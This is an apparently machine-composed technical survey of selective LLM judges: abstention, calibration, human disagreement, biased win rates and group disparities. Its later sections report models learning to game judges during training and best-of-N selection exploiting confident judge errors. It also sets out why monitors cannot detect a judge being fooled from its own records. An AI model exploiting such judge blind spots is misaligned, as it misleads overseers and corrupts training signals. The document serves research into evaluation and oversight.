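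This rule favours close pairs, which Xu and colleagues try not to send to their judge. The approaches differ because Zhao and Jun want a reward model that eventually gets the winner right on every pair, and a label on one close pair also improves its estimates on similar pairs, whereas Xu and colleagues want the best verdict now from a limited number of judge calls. Close pairs can also require many human labels. If 73% of people prefer one answer, about 13 independent labels are typically enough to identify the majority's choice with 95% confidence, but if 52.5% do, it takes about 1,100.

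## Human disagreement and the make-up of the accepted set

A judge's error rate depends on whose preference counts as the right answer. Jung and colleagues use the majority's choice for summaries, where several people labelled each pair, but a single person's choice for their two chat datasets. Badshah and colleagues count a verdict as right only if it matches the recorded human choice. They leave out pairs that people called ties, as Jung and colleagues do when they compare confidence signals.

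### What 90% agreement means on a divided question

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A verdict for A counts as correct when verdicts are scored against the majority preference. If every accepted comparison were split this way and the judge always sided with the majority, it would have 100% agreement, even though 40% of people would reject each verdict. The same judge would have 60% agreement if it were scored against one randomly chosen person, and no threshold could raise that to 90%.

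A guarantee of 90% agreement limits how often accepted verdicts differ from the reference label, but it doesn't mean that 90% of people would agree with each verdict. In one example from Jung and colleagues, Mistral-7B accepted a pair of summaries on which only 60% of annotators shared the majority's preference, and its verdict counted as correct. The judges abstained on another pair, where 75% agreed.

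The majority label can also be wrong when few people vote. On a question that splits the population 60/40, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will choose the less popular answer 35% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 32% of the time.

Leaving out ties creates a different problem, because a deployed judge will still receive pairs that people would call ties, and those pairs won't be labeled. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons are ties. The judge accepts 560 of the other 800 and gets 10% of those wrong, which meets its target. If it also picks a winner in 100 of the ties, and those verdicts count as errors, its selective risk is 24% (156/660). Whether they should count depends on how the verdicts are used. Showing a user either of two equally good answers does no harm, but a judge that always picks the longer one would distort a leaderboard or a training signal.

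Ties may explain some low agreement figures. On Auto-J, a chat benchmark that includes a tie label, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of pairs when it had to judge every pair. Jung and colleagues tentatively attribute this low agreement to the tie label.

### Hard questions and contested ones

A judge may be unsure because it cannot find the answer or because people disagree about it. Suppose a judge is 60% confident in its choice between two mathematical proofs, and equally confident in its choice between two poems. A mathematician could settle the choice of proof by finding the mistake in one of them. For the poems, the judge may have correctly estimated that 60% of readers prefer the one it chose.

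When the judge abstains on the proofs, the system should turn to a stronger judge, a search or an expert. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports gains from web search, which shows that more information can resolve some doubts of this kind. On the poems, a stronger judge could only estimate more precisely how people split, so the system should report the split or record that both answers are acceptable. One person could give the pair a definite label, but another might well have chosen differently.

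*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which omit context needed to understand the request, from vague concepts such as "stereotype". If judges often abstain for either reason, the developer should add the missing context or define the concept before paying for more verdicts.

A confidence score alone can't distinguish hard questions from contested ones. To find out which kind a judge is abstaining on, a developer can ask several people to label a random sample of those items. If people agree on an item, it was probably too hard for the judge. If they disagree, the item is contested or the instructions are unclear.

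Jung and colleagues ran this kind of test on 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena. They collected three to five new human labels per pair and set the judges' agreement target at 90%. The table shows averages for the pairs the judges withheld and for the pairs they accepted.

| | Withheld | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who chose the majority's answer | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| Length ratio of the two answers | 0.242 | 0.245 |
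| Word overlap between the answers | 0.623 | 0.592 |

Only the difference in human agreement was statistically significant. The judges therefore tended to abstain where people disagreed, and the test showed no sign that they relied on answer length or shared wording.

However, the difference in agreement is only about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap considerably. The scale is also narrower than it looks, because the majority's share would average between 69% and 75% even if three to five annotators chose at random. If people were either unanimous about a pair or choosing at random, about two fifths of the withheld pairs would be unanimous, compared with two thirds of the accepted ones. On this rough estimate, many abstentions were on pairs where people had a clear preference and a better judge could have helped.

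Many of the mismatches between judges and people also occur on contested items. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, the largest gaps between LLM and human scores were on answers where the human graders disagreed more with each other.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Even a complete record of raters' votes may not show which answers they consider acceptable. Suppose 30% of raters call each of two comments toxic and 70% call it not toxic. For the first comment, every rater thinks only their own answer is reasonable. For the second, the 70% think both answers are reasonable but choose "not toxic" when forced to pick. A filter that removes comments if at least half of raters would accept the label "toxic" should keep the first comment and remove the second, even though the votes are identical.

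Guerdan and colleagues study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a later version of the work on forced ratings described at the start. They ask each rater for a "response set" containing every rating the rater considers reasonable. They prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets only if the task is fully specified. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

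The earlier version's case study shows how the best judge can change. The Civil Comments dataset doesn't record whether people who rejected the label "toxic" would also have accepted it as reasonable, so the researchers tried several assumptions. They then compared each judge's decisions to allow or suppress comments with the decisions implied by the human ratings.

| Raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" but would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
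|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Agreement with the majority's forced rating selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet under every assumption, although Mistral Small was far better under the last two. Its perfect score isn't necessarily a sign of skill, because the same pattern would arise if Mistral Small accepted "toxic" as reasonable for nearly every comment and the assumption made people do the same.

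Simulations in the same version give some guidance on how to spend a labelling budget. With one human rating per item, the decision to allow or suppress differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. One rating per item on a fully specified task gave the same result as three on an underspecified task.

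Response sets would also change how often a judge needs to abstain. Suppose people consider both answers acceptable in 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and the judge matches the majority on half of those. If the majority verdict is treated as correct, the other 100 are errors, which could force a strict threshold. None of them are errors if a verdict is wrong only when people consider it unreasonable. That second definition suits a judge that selects an acceptable answer, but not one that estimates which answer more people prefer.

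### How abstention changes a win rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate how often one model beats another. That estimate can be wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes on the comparisons it accepts. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of 500 easy pairs and 50% of 500 hard ones, for a true win rate of 55%. If the judge accepts only the easy pairs, the estimate is 60%. Collecting more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 5-point bias. The bias can also make the worse model look better. If A won 52% of easy pairs and 44% of hard ones, the estimate would be 52% when A's true win rate was 48%.

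If $\hat w$ is the reported win rate, $w_{\text{acc}}$ the true rate on accepted pairs and $w$ the true rate on all pairs, the total bias is

$$\hat w - w = \underbrace{(\hat w - w_{\text{acc}})}_{\text{wrong verdicts}} + \underbrace{(w_{\text{acc}} - w)}_{\text{selection}}.$$

The part of the win-rate error caused by selection equals the share of pairs withheld times the difference in win rate between accepted and withheld pairs, which is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points in the example. The part caused by wrong verdicts can't exceed the selective risk, because each wrong verdict changes the count of wins by one. A guarantee on selective risk therefore limits the error from wrong verdicts but not the error from selection. Without any information about the withheld half, A's overall win rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

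*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) applies the same decomposition to language models that infer race from names. These models are classifiers rather than judges, but abstention has the same effect. The study covered 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for about half of the voters in the four main categories, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. Pyethnicity, a specialised classifier, was correct for 94.1% of voters when it labelled only the half it was most confident about, so Haiku's high accuracy depended on which voters it labelled.

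Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, compared with 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when the true share was 25%. Wrong labels explain only part of the gap. Among voters in the four main categories, 28% were Black, but only about 14% of those Haiku labelled were, so the estimate would have been far too low even if every label had been correct.

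Selection also distorted results within racial groups. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, and selection accounted for 4.4 of those years. Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, so reweighting the labelled voters by race couldn't correct the bias. A judge would have an equivalent problem if it abstained mostly on the long coding questions that one model answers well. Reweighting by subject would restore the share of coding questions but not the share of long ones.

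A second judge that decides every withheld item removes selection bias but adds its own errors. Filling Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's removed the selection part of the age bias, leaving a bias of only −0.11 years. But the combination understated the true gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters, 52.9 percentage points, by 26.2 points, while Haiku alone understated it by 19.1.

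Abstention also complicates comparisons between judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that read images and text, and in one experiment it let them answer "N/A" on deliberately altered items. It excluded items answered "N/A" from the scores and reported abstention rates separately. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL abstained on nearly half of the items for one measure, so their scores with and without the "N/A" option cover different sets of items.

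### Estimating the result for every item

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the withheld items. If $\phi$ is coverage, $\hat w$ the judge's win rate on accepted pairs and $\hat w_{\text{human}}$ the human win rate on the sample, the combined estimate is

$$\phi\,\hat w + (1-\phi)\,\hat w_{\text{human}}.$$

In the example, this is $0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 55\%$. With 100 human labels on the withheld half, that half contributes a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The sample has to be random. If annotators skip the pairs they find difficult, they introduce the same kind of bias.

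This estimate still includes the judge's errors on accepted pairs. Another estimator corrects them by combining a verdict on every item with a small random sample of human labels. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers model A on item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the human label in the same form. With $N$ verdicts and $n$ human labels, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} (y_i - f_i).$$

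The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second estimates the error in that rate. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers call their version prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but it is precise only if the judge is accurate.

The table shows the precision a developer can get from 200 human labels when a judge errs on 12% of a very large set of comparisons, equally often in each direction, and the true win rate is close to 50%.

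| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points |
| Judge's verdicts on all items, with one correction | 2.4 points |
| Corrected verdicts on accepted items, human labels on withheld items | 2.2 points |

The last row uses the judge from the first section, which has 70% coverage, a 5% error rate on accepted items and a 28% error rate on withheld ones. Splitting the 200 human labels about equally between the two groups gives the same precision as about 530 human labels without the judge. Ignoring the verdicts on withheld items works best here, because correcting a verdict adds more noise than using the human label directly once the error rate exceeds 25%. Abstention is therefore useful for estimating a win rate as long as people label some accepted items and some withheld ones.

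### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can also help some groups of items more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They chose tasks with misleading shortcuts, such as negation words in MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each group was defined by the correct label and whether the shortcut was present.

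Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify celebrities' hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals the model's confidence when the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

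| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the second group, abstention removes 74% of the right answers but only 62% of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, abstaining raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. A judge that favours long answers could have this problem when the shorter answer is better, since a large difference in length would make it both more confident and more often wrong.

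Jones and colleagues also provide a baseline for checking whether abstention favours some groups. The baseline accepts as many right and wrong predictions as the model does, but chooses them at random regardless of group. Suppose the judge from the first section made 80 of its 120 errors on 800 comparisons in standard English and 40 on 200 in a dialect. After abstention, it keeps 76% of its right verdicts and 29% of its wrong ones. If those shares were the same in both groups, the selective risk would be 4.1% for standard English and 8.8% for the dialect. If the actual risk for the dialect is higher than 8.8%, abstention has helped that group less than the baseline would. On the paper's five datasets, ordinary models did worse than the baseline on the worst group.

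Training that minimized the highest loss of any group largely solved the problem. The models had similar accuracy across groups when they answered every case, and abstaining improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset. This method requires group labels during training, which developers may not have.

Setting a separate error limit for each group doesn't make coverage equal. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this and warns that groups with high error rates will always receive fewer answers, but coverage also depends on how well confidence scores rank correct answers above errors. With a 10% limit, a group with a 20% error rate can have 89% coverage if all its errors have the lowest confidence, while a group with a 12% error rate and uninformative confidence can't meet the limit at any coverage. *The Margin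 Knows the Background* (2026) examines how different confidence scores from the same vision-language model affect coverage across groups when all groups share one threshold.

Rabanser and Papernot warn of strategic abstention, in which an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext for not serving certain people. A developer could similarly misuse a judge by choosing the confidence score that makes it abstain on the most comparisons that the developer's own model loses. Publishing coverage separately for each group and each pair of models would make this easier to detect.

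Even without abstention, reward models differ in accuracy across groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model, Beaver, on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. On questions about nationality, the answer Beaver scored highest was correct 33.0% of the time for East Asian people and 55.0% for Italians. Differences across all the demographic groups were statistically significant. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found gaps in performance on African American Language and suggested that its scarcity in preference data may contribute. Neither study measured how the gaps change when a reward model abstains.

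A single correction for each dialect may not be enough. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), every reward model's preference between standard and African American English changed direction depending on the task. An audit that averaged over tasks could miss opposite biases that cancel out, so developers should check each dialect on each task.

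## New domains and outputs optimized against the judge

The error guarantees for selective judges assume exchangeability, which in practice means that new items resemble the calibration set. Moving the judge to a new task can break this assumption. Using the judge's scores to select the outputs it grades, or to train the model that produces them, also breaks it and is usually more harmful because it favours outputs that the judge overrates.

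### Moving a judge to a new task

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested whether a correction to a judge's confidence still works on a different task. Thirteen judges, most of them small open models, received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then output the probability that the model's answer was correct. The questions came from eight domains, including school maths, programming and summarization. In each of 1,176 transfers, the researchers fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another. They counted a transfer as harmful if the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score than the originals.

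The difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers predicted failure only weakly. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) in the main experiments and 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. The paper gives an example of why this difference can mislead. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the rest a 25% chance, and both figures are accurate. In a new domain the pattern could reverse, so that answers scored at 75% are correct 25% of the time and those scored at 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, so the difference is zero, even though the judge is now more confident in the answers that are less likely to be correct.

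A few labels from the new domain helped more. The table shows what share of the 448 transfers in the main experiments were harmful. Temperature scaling adjusts one number, and Platt scaling adjusts two.

| Correction | Fitted on the old domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's main comparison, 9% against 34%, mixes two methods. With temperature scaling alone, the new labels reduced harm by only four percentage points. Corrections fitted on the old domain did more harm to better judges, whose original probabilities needed less correction. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made 55% of transfers worse.

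Either correction can change which verdicts pass a fixed threshold. In one test with a threshold of 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37%. Ranking quality also varied between domains, with AUROC changing by 0.12 on average, and no order-preserving correction can fix that. Sixteen labels are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the judge accepted all 16 items and got every one right, the 95% upper limit on its selective risk would be 17%.

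Unlabelled items from the new domain can't guarantee a repair, as the paper proves with an example. Suppose every new item looks the same and gets the same score, but 25% of the items are correct in one possible world and 75% in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any method must return the same probability in both, which is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. The same argument applies to a threshold, since only abstaining on all these items would be safe in both worlds.

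Unfamiliar items sometimes lower a judge's confidence, as they did for Xu and colleagues' reward model. Abstention can catch errors on such items, but optimizing outputs against the judge tends to produce errors that the judge makes with high confidence.

### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a judge approves half of all answers, and one approved answer in 50 is bad. Bad answers that the judge approves then make up 1% of all answers. Suppose also that the judge scores them above every good answer. The chance that at least one of them is among N answers is

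$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

| Answers per prompt | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 15% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 47% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 99% |

Every row uses the same judge and threshold. A developer who calibrated on single answers would expect a selective risk of 2%, and rising coverage would make the system look better.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent draws and that the 1% rate holds for every prompt. If all the bad answers were on a tenth of prompts, and made up 10% of the answers to those prompts, the risk could never exceed 10%, however many answers the model wrote. The calculation also assumes that bad answers outscore good ones. If the system picked at random among the approved answers, the risk in the original example would stay at 2%. Another remedy is for the developer to generate 64 answers to each calibration prompt,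 label only the highest-scoring one, and set the threshold from those labels. The calibration items then match what users will see.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect of selecting from up to N = 512 answers per question. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracted a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. The table shows the peak accuracy over all values of N, and then the accuracy at N = 512.

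| Questions | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where the researchers had trained it. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward worked better than combining it with the penalty. This suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing typical answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer also lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A wrong answer that looked ordinary might receive little penalty. The experiments always returned an answer, so they don't show whether abstaining when the top-ranked answer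 is unusual would work better.

### Training against a confident judge

Reinforcement learning applies this pressure at every update. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on GSM8K with a fixed judge's confidence as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and Wang recalibrated its confidence before training. The table shows results on held-out problems for five of the 12 pairings of judge and trained model, before training and after 150 steps.

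| Judge | Trained model | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Minimum selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 47% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 42% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 30% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 12% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 8% → 22% |

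The last column follows from the other two. If a judge accepts 91% of answers and 25% of all answers are correct, at least 66 of every 91 accepted answers are wrong. Coverage and selective risk rose together in every row. Wang also fixed a threshold for each judge before training. The share of wrong answers that passed the threshold was between 16% and 56% at the start of training and between 47% and 99% at the end.

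The judge's errors explain only part of the failure to improve. When Wang used correct labels as the reward, the larger trained model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one's did not clearly improve. The wrong answers the judges accepted were often fluent. In one, every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave this solution a confidence of 0.82, so it would have passed a threshold of 0.8.

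Judges that better separated right from wrong answers before training ended up accepting fewer wrong ones, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study that used LLM judges to check medical and science answers against lists of criteria, found a similar benefit with larger judge models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, quality peaked at step 200 and then declined. With GPT-OSS-120B, quality kept improving, but a reference panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the judge newly credited.

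*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before a verdict with judges that don't. Models trained against either kind eventually received almost the maximum reward from their own judge. A separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave poor scores to the models trained against non-reasoning judges and high scores to those trained against reasoning judges. Reasoning judges may be harder to exploit, but the separate judge is also an LLM, so the trained models could have found outputs that both judges overrate.

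High accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which flaw training would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each flaw before training by how often the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first flaw in only 6. Of two related judges, the one with higher accuracy on ordinary outputs (97.9% versus 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in one.

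The researchers had deliberately taught the models to produce these flaws. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them. A calibration set of 1,000 ordinary responses would have about a 90% chance of containing none, so the judge's errors on these flaws probably wouldn't show up in its risk-coverage curve. But the flaws' rarity also gave some protection, since models in control runs without the deliberate teaching didn't learn to exploit any of them within 300 training steps.

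*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that judge errors were harmless when they preserved the ranking of outputs, including for one LLM judge, but that training exploited verifiers that were too lenient. This is a reason for a selective judge to require more confidence to approve an output than to reject it. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that a different kind of caution, keeping a model closer to its starting point in an early phase of training on fixed data, could make later exploitation worse.

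### Errors that a whole panel shares

A panel may be harder to exploit than a single judge, because an output then has to mislead several judges at once. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. If each of $J$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

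$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 60% of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%. The judges share that remaining 50%, so it doesn't show up as disagreement. A panel that abstains when its members disagree will therefore accept outputs that mislead all of them in the same way.

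The judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the judges were right. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a test of the code or a human label.

Afrin and Shihab also limit the damage that selection can do. When the system picks the best of $K$ answers, its average score exceeds its true quality by at most

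$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

apart from any fixed offset for the prompt, where $v$ measures the spread of the panel's errors. The limit is 2.4 times $\sqrt{v}$ for 16 answers and 3.5 times for 512, so it grows slowly. But the formula assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve with variance $v$. If a few outputs get extremely inflated scores, a value of $v$ estimated from ordinary answers will be too small.

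According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when an LLM judge supplies the reward, a doubt shared by several judges becomes a refusal in the trained model, and using a jury of judges doesn't remove it. A shared blind spot can therefore make the trained model less useful even when it doesn't lead the judge to accept errors.

### Answering only when the data leave no doubt

Some theoretical methods guarantee few errors without assuming that new items resemble old ones, but they rely on other strong assumptions. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) assume that the labels contain no noise and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the labelled data and answers only when those candidates all agree.

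Suppose an answer is good if some measured quantity is above an unknown cutoff, and bad otherwise. The labelled data include a bad answer at 40, a good one at 60 and nothing in between. Every cutoff between 40 and 60 fits the data, so the judge should approve answers above 60, reject those below 40 and abstain on the rest. These verdicts can't be wrong, because every cutoff that fits the data gives the same ones, and the true cutoff is among them. This holds even if an adversary chooses the new items, but an adversary who chooses only items between 40 and 60 reduces coverage to zero.

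El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with certain zero error can have higher coverage. They also give a lower limit on coverage when new items do come from the same source as the labelled ones. With $|F|$ candidate rules and $m$ labelled items, coverage is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no less than

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, this guarantees 93% coverage if there are 100 candidate rules, but only 30% if there are 1,000 rules. With infinitely many rules, there may be no guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear classifiers where coverage is zero for any finite number of labels, because every new item falls where some of the remaining rules disagree.

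An LLM judge doesn't meet the assumptions. People disagree about preferences, so the labels contain noise. A large network can also represent so many rules that, for almost any new answer, some rules that fit all the old labels would give one verdict and others would give the opposite. A judge that followed this strategy literally would abstain on nearly everything.

### Abstaining under arbitrary inputs

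Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a small number of errors in exchange for higher coverage. They also assume a fixed labelling rule from a known class, and in addition require a batch of unlabelled new items before the system decides where to abstain. An adversary who knows the classifier may choose these items. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled items.
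2. Search the class for an alternative that agrees with this classifier on the labelled items but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and search again among the remaining items.
4. Stop when no alternative disagrees on more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the new items.

The true rule is one of the possible alternatives, and it agrees with all the labels. So if the classifier had accepted and misclassified more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new items, the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also abstains on few items of the familiar kind, because each alternative has to agree with the classifier on the labelled data.

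The amount of data required depends on the complexity $d$ of the class (its VC dimension, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way). With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled items, the joint risk on new items and the abstention rate on familiar ones are, with probability $1-\delta$, each at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For a very simple class with $d=10$, this is about 17% with 10,000 items of each kind and 6% with 100,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$, no method can guarantee that both quantities are below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 11% when $\eta$ is 10%.

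The guarantee doesn't limit abstentions on the new items themselves. If the new items don't overlap with the old ones, the algorithm may abstain on all of them. A practical version trains a classifier to distinguish new items from old ones and abstains on those that are clearly new. This worked on handwritten letters. In the audit of judge calibration, however, a simple text classifier could distinguish the domains almost perfectly, so the same rule would have abstained on nearly every item from a new domain.

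In the letter experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues also tested SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain without using the new items. They trained it on lowercase letters, then tested it on sets in which half the letters were capitals or slightly altered copies of letters that a classifier had misread.

| Test letters | Abstention rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowercase | 21.1% | 0.02% |
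| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Half altered copies of misread letters | 24.0% | 76.8% |

The last error rate can't describe the whole mixed set, because altered copies would make up only about 48% of the accepted letters if SelectiveNet accepted ordinary letters at its usual rate. That error rate probably refers to the altered copies alone. The abstention rate still shows the problem, since it more than doubled for unfamiliar letters but hardly changed when the adversary repeated confident errors.

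### Systems that don't try to mislead

Measured risk-coverage performance can be enough for routine oversight of a system that doesn't try to mislead the judge. If the model, the judge and the mix of tasks stay fixed, and the judge's scores don't influence which outputs reach it, a representative calibration set gives the right error rate. Ordinary changes of task are harder to handle, but a developer can often notice them and collect new labels.

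Outputs can be optimized against the judge even when nobody intends to mislead it. Best-of-N selection only picks the output with the highest score, and the models in Wang's experiments were only learning from their rewards. A developer who tries ten system prompts and keeps the one with the best judged results can cause the same effect. The problem can arise whenever any part of the process favours outputs because the judge approves of them. If the selection step is fixed, the developer can include it in the calibration by labelling the selected outputs. This doesn't work for continued training, because later versions of the model may produce errors that were absent when the developer set the threshold.

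A system that tried to mislead its judge could cause these problems without any training. Like the adversary in the letter experiment, it would need only one confident error by the judge that it could exploit repeatedly. A good risk-coverage curve on the system's past outputs would then be weak evidence of how reliably the judge would score future ones.

### What monitoring can detect

Coverage is the easiest quantity to monitor because it requires no labels. If a judge normally accepts 70% of 1,000 items a week, chance moves that figure by about 1.4 percentage points, so a fall to 60% is a clear sign that something has changed. A rise also deserves investigation. It may mean that the model has improved, but in Wang's experiments coverage rose as the judges accepted more wrong answers.

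Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why the judge's own records can't settle which explanation is right. If $p$ is coverage and $q$ is selective risk, the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. This share falls while coverage rises whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

If coverage rises from 60% to 70% and selective risk rises from 10% to 25%, the share of all cases that are both accepted and judged correctly falls from 54% to 52.5%. A training system that rewards acceptance would still give a higher reward, because more cases are accepted.

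They prove that no monitor can detect the change from the prompts, outputs, verdicts and training records alone. Two worlds can have the same verdicts even if every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it proceeds identically in both worlds and leaves the same records. A monitor would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. More data from the same judge can't help, but correctness labels on some accepted outputs can. In their experiments, using such labels to adjust training reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

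The developer should draw these outputs at random from the accepted ones, after the model has produced them, so that the model has no information about which ones will be audited. Suppose a judge has a selective risk of 5%, and people label 50 accepted outputs each week. An alarm set to go off at seven or more errors would do so by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the risk rose to 20%, the alarm would have a 90% chance of going off in the first week. If the risk rose only to 8%, the chance would be 10% a week, so the developer should also track total errors over several weeks.

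Random sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If one accepted output in 1,000 contains a serious exploit, labelling 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs a week would find one about every 20 weeks. Labelling extra outputs with the highest scores may find exploits sooner, because selection and training push outputs towards high scores. These extra labels should stay separate from the random sample, or they will bias the estimate of selective risk. All the labels must also come from a source that doesn't share the judge's errors. A second LLM could miss the same fluently written mistake as the judge, but running the code or checking the arithmetic would catch it.
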